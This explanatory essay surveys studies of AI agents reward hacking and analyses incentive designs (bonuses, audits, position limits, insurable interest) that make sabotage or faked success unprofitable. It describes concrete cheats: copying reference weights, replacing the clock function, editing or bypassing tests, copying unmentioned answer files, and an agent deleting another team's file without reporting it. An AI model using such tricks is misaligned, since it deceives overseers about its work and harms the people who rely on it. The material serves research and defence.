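An agent can also break a check in a way that counts as a pass. An early example comes from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by simulated evolution, favouring the versions that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because it had no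 numbers out of order.

In another experiment, GenProg's score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. A random change caused one version of the program to delete those files. The scoring code gave full marks when it found no answers to compare, so that version and every other one scored perfectly.

A simulated aircraft landing had the same weakness. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design a braking system that would stop a plane smoothly on an aircraft carrier. The evolved system sometimes applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the plane or the pilot and gave very bad braking a perfect score.

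### Visible scoring code and impossible tests

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, and in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. The models could read all of the scoring code on RE-Bench, which METR thought probably helped explain why hacking was about 43 times as common there. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as difficulty and instructions.

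Reading the scoring code makes a hack easier to find. One RE-Bench task was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, while leaving the resulting weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) almost unchanged. The scoring code timed the program and compared its weights with a reference set. An agent that knows this can copy the reference weights and skip the training. METR reported hacking in nearly every run of this task. It also saw agents replace the function that reads the clock, so that the scoring code recorded a false time.

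Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, so that no honest solution could pass. If a function should return 4, the tests in a "one-off" version required 5, while those in a "conflicting" version required both 4 and 5. They told the model to follow the task's written description over the tests. A model could pass only by violating that description, so its pass rate directly measures cheating.

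GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. In the main experiments, the models could run commands and edit files on SWE-bench but could only submit answers on LiveCodeBench, so the LiveCodeBench rate may be lower partly because GPT-5 had fewer opportunities to cheat.

Models also differed in how they cheated. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 often used more elaborate methods, such as the object that equals any text. If only effort mattered, they would presumably have edited the tests too. The instructions banned editing the tests, so GPT-5 and o3 may have avoided openly breaking a rule even when that was the easiest way to pass. Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

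### Harder work with the same shortcuts

Thaman's experiment is the best evidence that the difficulty of honest work affects cheating on software tasks. Thaman gave 13 models jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs, all of which they could complete honestly. Each job had a standard version and a hard version with more data, tighter limits and misleading extra files, but the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs typically took 12 tool calls (commands or file operations) on the standard version and 23 on the hard one.

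| Model | Runs with cheating, standard | Runs with cheating, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in every model. However, the hard versions added extra hidden checks as well as more work, and a model may cheat because it doesn't know how to solve a problem, regardless of the effort involved.

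In one task, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls. Instead, o3 found a file of ready-made answers that the task description didn't mention, and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed that file, o3 did the work honestly.

Some models gave ease as their reason. One model, asked to speed up a program, considered changing the number of iterations in the speed test instead and wrote, "This is simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm." A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its behaviour, but here it matches the pattern in the rates.

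Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original task was easier, which seems to conflict with this pattern. But the chance of passing an impossible test honestly is zero however hard the original task was. A harder original task may well make cheating harder, because an agent has to understand a large project before it can work out what will satisfy the tests. Zhong and colleagues suggest roughly this explanation, and if they are right, the result fits the idea that the difficulty of the cheat matters.

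Training also affects how often a model cheats. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same design and the same initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Thaman found that, given the same shortcuts, V3 cheated in 0.6% of its runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models differ in everything that happened after the initial training, so the comparison can't show that the rewards alone caused the gap.

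### What instructions and stricter environments changed

Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions, all of which banned editing the tests. The loosest also told the model to pass them all. The strictest told it to stop if a test was wrong and explain the problem. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest wording almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Strict wording helped much less on SWE-bench.

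The researchers had more success there when they let models end a task by submitting a short phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5 and o3 then cheated far less, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Asking for help is very easy, but it doesn't pass the tests, so a model that chose only by its score would never have done it. Some of the cheating seems to have happened because models had no acceptable way to stop.

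Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how instructions affected cheating by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Each task required the model to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. With no warning about cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. The harshest instructions listed banned behaviour and said that cheating would mean automatic failure. They reduced cheating overall, but four models cheated more. They also shifted some of the remaining cheating from the easiest route, searching the web for answers, to probing the system that ran the test.

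Instructions also had mixed effects in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. The tests included impossible coding problems and impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

| Models and tasks | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
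| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench (Zhong and colleagues) | Strict instructions | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench (Zhong and colleagues) | Strict instructions | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench (Zhong and colleagues) | Option to ask for help | 54% | 9% |
| o3, SWE-bench (Zhong and colleagues) | Option to ask for help | 49% | 12% |
| 22 models, cybersecurity (Kouremetis) | Strict instructions and a threat | 33.0% | 8.5% |
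| Mythos Preview, coding (*Reward Hacking*) | Instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding (*Reward Hacking*) | Instruction not to hack | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use (*Reward Hacking*) | Instruction not to hack | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| 13 models, mixed jobs (Thaman) | Stricter environment | 6.5% | 0.8% |

The stricter environment in the last row protected the scoring files, limited what the agent could read, and verified individual steps. Models still completed 82.8% of jobs correctly, compared with 83.2% before, so most of the cheating had been unnecessary. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but models also did worse on the original, possible tasks. Letting models read but not change the tests avoided most of that loss, though they could still write answers that fitted only the tests.

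### Rates in 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five had cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The share of runs in which a model tried to cheat, successfully or not, ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*). The institute had accidentally made one task impossible by configuring it wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert.

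The security company Gray Swan began publishing a wider comparison in December. Its test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

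| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All of these models faced the same scenarios, so each could take the same shortcuts. A stronger model may find the honest work easier, which would explain part of the spread, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Developers can evidently train models to leave many easy shortcuts alone.

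A low cheating rate on one test may not carry over to another. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described tests on tasks with planted shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models tie in Gray Swan's results. On one of the tasks, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same sentence added, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a model could cheat less in an obvious test than in real work.

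Researchers also disagree about what counts as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) counts reading the tests as a hack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not, as long as the agent leaves the tests unchanged. Some undeserved passes also result from mistakes rather than exploits. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task asked for and received credit, even though it put them in a new file instead of the required one. It is therefore much safer to compare results within a study than between studies.

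### Useless results that broke nothing

In many well-known cases of reward hacking, the agent doesn't benefit from any failure or damage. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average scored about 20% more than human players. The boat caught fire and ran into other boats along the way, but this earned the agent no points.

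The boat agent circled a lagoon because that earned more points than following the course for the same time. Circling took as much driving, so the boat is a poor example even of agents taking the easiest route. The robot arm that flipped a red block over instead of stacking it is a better example, because flipping was easier than stacking, but it left both blocks intact.

In 1994, Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design creatures that could move across the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* explains that he scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is fast and doesn't require legs. Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping creatures, and scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some evolved into a long pole with a heavy top. They kicked the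 foot of the pole upwards as they toppled, and scored nearly ten times as much as creatures that really jumped.

In these cases the easy result was useless to the designer, but the agent didn't have to break anything to produce it, so a designer who looked only for sabotage would have missed every case.

### What a direct test would need

The software experiments give good evidence that agents often take an easy route to a pass, and that they do so more when honest work gets harder. Sometimes the easy route involves breaking something, and disabling a single test can hide any number of faults in a program. But in all of these experiments, agents broke the check so that their work would count as a success. No agent was rewarded for failing, so the results can't show whether agents would choose failure if it scored as well as success.

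In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The task required deleting things, and one large deletion was an easy way to free up space. The damage to the other team was a side effect and earned the agent nothing extra.

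Complaints from users also leave the question open. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, cited in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 17.2% of them as destructive actions and only 1.2% as tampering with tests. But people notice missing files more readily than weakened tests, and nobody has verified the reports. The reports also don't show whether the agents gained anything from the damage.

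None of these studies gave agents mirrored targets, meaning opposite outcomes of the same task with the same reward for each. Researchers could do this with copies of the migration, giving the agent 100 points if the work finished by Friday on some copies and 100 points if it was late on others. Comparing how much effort the agents needed would show which outcome was easier to cause. On a third set of copies, the agent would earn 100 points for correctly predicting either outcome, and researchers would record which outcome it pushed toward.

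They would also need a version in which success was easier, such as the stalled migration that needs only one restart command. If the forecasting agents locked tables in the ordinary version and restarted the work in the stalled one, effort would explain both choices. If the agents caused failure in both, effort wouldn't explain their leaning towards failure. If the agents left the work alone in both, their training or instructions would be restraining them.

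The chance of success should start near one half, so that the forecasting agents have enough to gain by interfering. Their instructions should not mention causing a failure, because an agent that locks a table after such a hint may only be doing what it thinks the researchers want.

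## Setting payments so that sabotage does not pay

A company doesn't have to wait for such a test, because it can set rewards so that causing a failure never earns the agent the most. In the original migration example, the agent earns 100 points for a correct prediction, loses 40 if it forces success, and loses 2 if it forces failure. Suppose the company adds a bonus of b points if the migration finishes by Friday, whatever the agent predicted.

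| Plan | Average earnings | b = 30 | b = 50 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call success, do nothing | 70 + 0.7b | 91 | 105 | 140 |
| Call success and force it | 60 + b | 90 | 110 | 160 |
| Call failure and force it | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

Forcing success beats forcing failure when 60 + b is more than 98, so the bonus has to exceed 38. In general,

b > c_S − c_F

The extra payment for success must be larger than the extra cost of causing success. As before, this condition doesn't depend on the payment for a correct call or the starting chance of success. When the extra payment is just above 38, the agent's best plan is to repair the conversion jobs, which earns more than the roughly 97 it would get for doing nothing.

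If the company only wants the agent to leave the migration alone, a much smaller bonus than this condition requires may be enough. Securing the larger migration, which has 1,000 jobs, costs 400 points, so repairing it beats sabotage only when the bonus exceeds 398. But doing nothing beats sabotage once 70 + 0.7b exceeds 98, which takes a bonus of just over 40. Above that, the agent has no reason to lock the table, although it won't repair anything until the bonus passes about 1,233.

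These thresholds depend on costs and chances that the company may not know. A bonus of 100, equal to the payment for a correct call, works even if the company doesn't know them. An agent that calls failure and does nothing then earns 100 whatever happens, either for the correct call or as the bonus. Locking the table can only reduce its earnings. The principal-aligned scoring rules described earlier apply the same idea to probability forecasts.

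The company could also deduct b points for a failure instead of adding b for a success. The gaps between the plans stay the same, so the agent makes the same choice. This would save money with human staff, but they might refuse to work on a risky project if they had to pay for its failure.

### Limits on bets against a project

People who work on a project often already have a stake in its success. Robin Hanson's chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's book uses this stake to set limits on employees' bets in a company's betting market. For example, suppose an employee's professional reputation gains at least $200 in value if a project finishes on time, and the company considers a gain of $100 enough to keep the employee from harming the project. The company can then let the employee bet on delay, as long as the employee would still gain at least $100 overall from an on-time finish.

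Suppose each bet costs $50 and pays $100 if the project is late.

| Bets on delay | Employee's total if on time | Employee's total if late | Gain from finishing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| 1 | $150 | $50 | $100 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $50 | $150 | −$100 |

Hanson's limit allows one bet. With three bets, the employee would be $100 better off if the project were late, before counting the effort of delaying it.

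The limit has to apply to the payout, not to the money spent. If delay seemed unlikely and each bet cost only $10, an employee could buy five of them for $50. The employee would then have $150 if the project finished on time and $450 if it was late.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, where traders have no stake in the project apart from their bets, even a small net bet on failure gives a trader a reason to hinder the work. That supports limiting an insider's net position, and suggests staff with no other stake in the project shouldn't bet on delay at all. Hanson proposes giving such staff a bonus for finishing on time and letting them trade it away. An employee with a $100 bonus who expects a delay could bet $50 on it at even odds, and would then have $50 whether or not the project was late.

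That trade gives the company useful information, because many such bets would raise the price of delay, but it also removes the employee's financial reason to help. Employees who expect the project to fail are the most likely to make the trade, so a company that needs their effort may want to set the limit above zero.

### Insurance and the interest in a loss

Insurance law has restricted similar bets since the eighteenth century. A fire policy pays if a building burns down, so it resembles a bet that the building will burn. If a building is worth $200,000 to its owner and the policy pays $100,000, the owner still loses $100,000 in a fire. If the policy pays $300,000, the owner gains $100,000 and has a reason to start a fire. A stranger with a policy on the same building would gain the whole payout.

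In the 1740s the British Parliament banned people from insuring British ships in which they had no interest, after complaints that such policies had led to the deliberate loss of ships. The *Life Assurance Act 1774* extended the rule to lives and other events. It voided a policy if the person it benefited had no interest in the life or event, and it limited the payout to the value of that interest. This limit is much like Hanson's position limit, except that it lets the policyholder's remaining stake fall to zero.

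Lawyers call the requirement *insurable interest*. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2008), which advise on law reform in Britain, explain that the policyholder must broadly gain from the survival of whatever the policy covers, or suffer from its loss. As a further safeguard, most property insurance pays only for what the policyholder has lost, so a company can't claim for the destruction of a van it never had.

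Some car insurance pays more than the owner loses, because it covers the price of a new car even after the old one has lost much of its value. Owners with this cover are more likely to report a theft near the end of it, usually about two years after they bought the car.

A life is harder to value than property. British law lets people insure the life of a spouse or civil partner for any amount, on the assumption that affection outweighs the money. An employer has to show a financial interest, and may be able to insure an employee only for their value to the business during a notice period.

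An interest can also disappear after the policy begins. The two commissions note that people may keep a policy on a former spouse after a divorce. Similarly, an employee who resigns may still hold bets that the project will be delayed, even though their reputation no longer depends on it.

Selling a policy has the same effect. John Burchard needed money for an operation, so he sold his life insurance policy to a doctor, A. H. Grigsby, for $100 and a promise to pay the remaining premiums. Grigsby had no interest in Burchard's survival. The US Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1911, even though Justice Holmes wrote that a policy on a stranger's life creates a "sinister counter interest" in that person's death. Holmes reasoned that the original rule already keeps most dangerous people from taking out policies, and that banning resale would make honest policies less valuable to their owners.

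Australia decided the requirement wasn't worth its complications and abolished it, leaving insurers to avoid selling dangerous policies. The two British commissions were inclined to keep it for life insurance, partly because a market in policies on celebrities' lives might be dangerous. For property, they thought paying only for actual losses was enough protection.

### What each method costs in information

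A company can make sabotage unprofitable by paying a bonus for success, capping the stakes, or refusing to pay for correct predictions of failure. For the migration example, the table shows what each method would require to work at any starting chance of success, even if repairs are too expensive to consider.

| Method | Setting | What the company must know | Information it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
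| Bonus | 100 points for success | The payment for a correct call | None |
| Cap | Less than 4 points for a correct call | The cheapest way to cause failure | Facts that take more than 2 points of effort to find |
| Ban | Nothing for a correct call of failure | Which outcome is both cheap and harmful | Warnings of failure |

The cap follows from the earlier result that forcing an outcome can add at most R × min(p, 1 − p) to the agent's earnings. This limit is highest, at R/2, when success and failure are equally likely, so a lock that costs 2 points isn't worth buying if R is below 4.

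Unfortunately, the same formula, R × min(p, 1 − p), gives the value of honest research. An agent that learned the result in advance would earn R for certain, instead of R times the probability of the more likely outcome. A cap low enough to make a 2-point lock unprofitable therefore also makes any research that costs 2 points or more unprofitable. The cap would have to be even lower if the agent found a cheaper way to cause failure.

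Markets with small stakes can forecast well. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university project that takes bets on elections, limits each trader's investment to $500. According to Hahn and Tetlock, its prices were more accurate than polls over 75% of the time across four elections. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites research by Clinton and Huang suggesting that tight limits also preserved accuracy at PredictIt, a political betting site. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that some contracts on Kalshi, a newer exchange, permit positions of several million dollars.

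People who bet on elections may follow politics for pleasure and already know a lot about it, so they need little payment to share what they know. An agent that responds only to its reward has no such motive. The Iowa results therefore don't show that an agent would inspect 100 conversion jobs for a chance at 4 points.

The most direct way to remove the reward for sabotage is to ban bets on failure, as the NBA's betting partners did when they stopped offering unders on some players. But an agent that earns points only for correct predictions of success will predict success every time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz explain in *Corporate Prediction Markets* that companies became interested in internal markets partly because staff withhold bad news when they believe messengers get punished. Banning bets on delay would discourage the reports these markets were meant to bring out, though pessimists could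 still convey some information by selling their success tickets or declining to buy any.

Hanson suggests that some managers may resist a market that shows the real odds of meeting a deadline, because they often take advantage of their employees' overconfidence to get more work out of them.

### Unequal payments and what a model learns

A company might compromise by paying 100 points for correctly predicting success and 15 for correctly predicting failure. Sabotage would then earn 13 points, less than an idle agent can earn on average, whatever the starting chance of success. But an agent that only made forecasts would predict success whenever the chance of success was above 13%, the point where both predictions earn about the same on average (100 × 0.13 ≈ 15 × 0.87). It would also have little reason to investigate, because when the chance of success is 70%, knowing the result in advance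 is worth 4.5 points under this scheme, compared with 30 under equal payments.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in programs that classify images. A *loss function* is the formula that measures a model's errors during training. Developers often weight these errors unequally, so that missing a case of pneumonia counts for much more than a false alarm. Autor and colleagues gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of other classes in a model that reads chest X-rays. They compared this with training the model on equal weights and adjusting its predictions afterwards to reflect the same preference.

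The model trained on equal weights did better even when scored with the unequal loss function. Its average loss was 0.749, versus 0.805 for the model trained on unequal weights, a reduction of about 7%. Its worst result in five runs beat the other model's best. Across all the image tasks, the reduction ranged from 1.4% for one lung condition to 27% for pictures of cats. The classifications improved less, and for two chest conditions they didn't improve on average.

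Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that training has to encourage: learning what an image probably shows, and choosing an answer that reflects how serious each kind of mistake is. With 99-to-1 weights, the best output for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia is about 92%, and the best output for one with a 50% chance is 99%. Since the two answers are almost the same, the model gains little by learning to tell the images apart.

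The experiments are evidence against putting the company's preferences into the payment for accuracy, as the compromise does. They don't show that a bonus for success would make an agent's forecasts worse. They covered only classifiers, which can't change what an X-ray shows. The migration bonus is also the same whatever the agent predicts, so a forecaster that doesn't interfere still gains 30 points from advance knowledge.

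Equal payments are safe for a classifier but reward sabotage by an agent that can lock the table. A company could therefore split the work between two agents. One would make forecasts, with no power to change the database, and earn the same payment for a correct forecast whichever outcome occurs. The other would do the migration and earn points only if it succeeds. The forecaster could still influence events through its predictions, but it couldn't delay the migration directly.

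### Stakes that the company doesn't see

The calculations so far assume that the company knows everything the agent could gain from a failure. Suppose the agent also answers support requests and earns 3 points for each one. If a failed migration produces 50 extra requests, sabotage earns 248 points instead of 98. With a bonus of 100, forcing success earns only 160, so the bonus is too small. It would have to exceed 188, the original 38 plus the 150 points from support requests. Different teams may have written the two objectives, and neither one alone rewards sabotage this heavily.

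People can hide their stakes in an outcome by betting elsewhere. In *Your Enemies Can Use Your Prediction Markets Against You*, the blogger lsusr (2022) imagines that Earth runs a market on whether a friendly government on Ceres will fall. Earth doesn't want a coup, so it bets that one will happen, which lets other traders profit if the government survives. Mars wants a coup, so it bets that the government will survive. Space pirates can take the other side of Mars's bets and then overthrow the government for profit.

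One reader proposed letting outside traders hold only the contracts that pay if there is no coup. lsusr replied that traders could write their own contracts elsewhere and use Earth's market to hedge their risk. The reader objected that the pirates would then be using a different market. lsusr considered the separation only a legal cover, because Earth's money would still indirectly fund the other market. A company faces a simpler version of this problem, since anyone can privately promise an employee money if a project is late.

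Exchanges can at least find out more about their customers. The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reported in June 2026 that Kalshi had begun requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work. This may reveal an employee who bets on the employer's project, but not a friend who bets on the employee's behalf. In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, Hanson first recommends making sure investigators can get trading records when they suspect a crime. According to Hanson, successful sabotage seems to happen only when one person can bet their own money, do the damage personally and feel fairly safe from detection.

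Individual limits also fail when people share the proceeds. An employee who has reached Hanson's limit still loses $100 if the project is late. But if five friends outside the company each hold a bet that pays $100 for a delay, they could pay the employee $150 to cause one and still have $350 to divide. The company would have to add up the whole group's stakes, which it can hardly do if it doesn't know who the friends are. Copies of one AI model could cause the same problem if they worked for each other's reward.

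### Why a larger bonus doesn't stop faking

A bonus for success rewards anything that makes the migration count as finished. Suppose the agent can spend 5 points early in the week to ensure the status record reads "finished" on Friday, whatever happens to the database. It then earns 95 + b, which is 100 for a correct call plus the bonus b, minus the 5 points it spent.

| Bonus | Sabotage | Honest repairs | Faked success |
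|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 60 | 95 |
| 10 | 98 | 70 | 105 |
| 50 | 98 | 110 | 145 |
| 100 | 98 | 160 | 195 |

Honest repairs cost 40 and faking costs 5, but both earn the same bonus, so faking comes out 35 points ahead in every row. Faking also beats sabotage once the bonus exceeds 3. If a company raised the bonus to 50 to get honest repairs, it would get a false record instead.

The company might still prefer that the agent edit the record rather than commit sabotage, because the engineers would still have a 70% chance of finishing on time, whereas a locked table makes them fail. But in the other 30% of cases, the staff would arrive on Monday expecting a working system and find a half-copied database.

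Position limits, insurable interest requirements and bans on payments for failure don't help when an agent can fake success. They keep the agent's stake in success, so it can still gain by faking it.

A larger bonus can discourage faking only if the company sometimes discovers the false record and withholds the payment. If it discovers a quarter of them, faking earns an average of

0.75 × (100 + b) − 5

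Honest repairs earn more than this once b exceeds 40. At a bonus of 50, repairs earn 110, faking 107.5, doing nothing 105 and sabotage 98. If the company discovers only a tenth of the false records, the bonus has to exceed 250, and if it discovers none, no bonus is large enough.

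## Writing targets and checks that hold in both directions

A company wants honest work to earn the agent at least as much as sabotage or faking. With a bonus of 50, honest repairs earn 110, sabotage earns 98 and undetected faking earns 145. If the company can't afford a larger bonus, it can try to catch more of the false records instead.

Suppose an audit catches a share d of fakes, and a caught agent gets nothing. Faking then earns an average of

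150(1 − d) − 5

This falls below 110 once d exceeds 35/150, or about 23%, where 35 is the effort that faking saves and 150 is the payment at risk. If an audit always exposes a fake, the company needs to audit only one migration in four, provided the agent can't tell which one. A fine of 150 points on top of the lost payment would lower the required share to about 12%.

If an audit also wrongly rejects a share w of honest migrations, repairs earn 150(1 − w) − 40 points. They beat faking only if d, the share of fakes caught, exceeds w by more than 23 percentage points. For example, if an audit catches 40% of fakes but rejects 20% of honest work, repairs earn 80 points and faking earns 85. Once w passes 8%, repairs also earn less than the 98 points from locking the table, which can bring sabotage back.

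The 23% figure assumes that the agent fakes the record early in the week, whatever the engineers do. An agent can do better by waiting to see whether the engineers meet the target. In 70% of weeks they meet it without help, and the agent collects 150 points without doing any work. In the other 30%, it edits the record at the last minute. Its average earnings are then 148.5 − 45d, so the audit has to catch about 86% of fakes before repairs earn more. By Friday evening, an agent that has missed the target would get nothing anyway, so it risks only the 5 points of effort by faking. If getting caught also carries a fine of 300 points, catching 29% of fakes is enough.

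### Paired measures

Many measures have an extreme that is easy to reach. The agent, for example, locked the table so that the migration couldn't lose any records. The company can add a second measure that would score badly at this extreme, such as the share of records that reach the new database. For language models, tests for wrongful refusals are a second measure of this kind.

The agent's best choice can depend on how the company combines the two. Suppose the company awards 100 points times the average of the share moved and the share kept intact. An agent that locks the table on Monday scores 0% and 100%, which gives it 50 points, or 48 after subtracting 2 for effort. Honest repairs net about 60, but if they took 60 points of effort they would net only 40, and locking the table would score higher. If the company multiplies the two shares instead, a locked table scores zero however hard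 the repairs are.

Multiplying also has drawbacks. If a broken server prevents any records from moving before Friday, the score is zero whatever happens to the old records, so the agent has no reason to keep them safe. The company also has to protect two measurements from faking instead of one.

### Averages and the five-minute Bitcoin contract

A lock at 4:55 on Friday works because the script reads the record only once. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract had the same weakness because a single price at the end of each window decided who won. Dai and colleagues at Stanford and Singapore Management University compared two ways to fix this.

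One option is a longer window. Polymarket already had a fifteen-minute contract that settled in the same way and had been the most heavily traded of its type. In the last ten seconds before settlement, net trading on the large exchange Binance rose by about 7% for the fifteen-minute contract, compared with about 50% for the five-minute contract. Dai and colleagues detected no effect of the fifteen-minute contract on the price.

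Their model suggests why. Each order moves the price one step up or down, and a manipulator's late push changes the result only if buying and selling have almost exactly balanced by then. If 30% of orders come from traders who know the asset's value, the chance of this is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and under 4% after thirty. A manipulator can still push the price after thirty orders, but will rarely change the result.

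The other fix is to settle on an average price. Polymarket adopted a 60-second average in August 2026, so a trader who raises the price by $60 for the last ten seconds raises the settlement price by only $10. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days after it, again selecting windows with unusually heavy trading in the last ten seconds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
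| Wins by a side with at most a 10% chance, when heavy late trading backed it | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Wins by such a side in normal windows | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Earnings of 921 suspect accounts in windows with heavy late trading | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because Dai and colleagues again picked the accounts by their earlier profits, which may partly reflect luck. The win rates don't have this problem. Bloomberg had reported on the study about three weeks before the switch, which may have scared some manipulators away. But publicity doesn't explain why the remaining pushes stopped working. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had started pushing the price throughout the minute instead.

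An average is slower to reflect real news. Ten seconds before the close, five sixths of it is already fixed, so a real jump in Bitcoin's price at that point moves the average by only about a sixth as much.

Averaging alone wouldn't protect the migration, because one lock can make a migration with 100 finished jobs count as unfinished. The company would first need to replace "finished" with a quantity, such as the share of jobs that work. If it averaged that share over 60 hourly readings during the weekend, a brief lock on one job would spoil at most one reading of one job, or 1 part in 6,000. But an agent that finishes on Saturday would then lose very little, and a database with 99 working jobs would score 99% even if the staff couldn't use it. A longer period also helps only if no single event decides the score. With a target like "no outages this month", one outage would decide it.

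### Several sources

Before the switch, the Bitcoin contract already drew on many exchanges. Several data firms each averaged prices across exchanges, and the data network Chainlink published the middle value. A manipulator could still move the combined price with a large enough push on Binance, because the exchanges' prices weren't independent. Traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges close those gaps quickly, so prices elsewhere would follow. Polymarket still takes its averages from Chainlink, so the difference came from averaging over time, not from new sources.

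Suppose the company collects three reports on the migration, one each from a script, an engineer and a staff member who tries the new system. The agent can corrupt each report for 5 points.

| Rule for counting the migration as finished | Cost of faking "finished" | Cost of faking "unfinished" |
|---|---|---|
| Any one report says so | 5 | 15 |
| At least two say so | 10 | 10 |
| All three say so | 15 | 5 |

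A company worried about false success might require all three reports to confirm success, but then a single corrupted report could block a real one. A majority rule makes both kinds of faking equally hard. It also protects well against accidents, because three independent reports that are each wrong 5% of the time produce a wrong majority only 0.7% of the time. It protects less well against an agent, because faking "finished" still earns 140 and the share of fakes that the audit has to catch falls only from 23% to 20%.

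Extra sources make it harder to falsify the record of an event, but not to cause the event. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature switched in August from the National Weather Service to The Weather Company. Hardly anyone can change the temperature of New York, so a manipulator would probably tamper with the reading. Adding a second source would make that harder, but replacing one source with another doesn't. Gil also mentions fears that betting on flight cancellations could lead people to get flights cancelled. Extra sources wouldn't prevent that, because they would all correctly report the cancellation.

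### Cancelled payments and crashed checks

The company can cancel the payment if it finds that somebody interfered with the migration. This removes the reward for detected interference, but it may also help someone who would rather have no result.

Suppose a trader pays $70 for 100 success tickets, and by Thursday the migration has only a 10% chance of finishing, so the 100 tickets together are worth $10 on average. If the company refunds everybody after interference, the trader gains $60 on average by tampering with the record in a way that someone will notice. An agent that loses points for a failed migration has a similar reason to get the whole week cancelled. In a race between two agents, the losing agent could leave obvious edits in its rival's half of the database.

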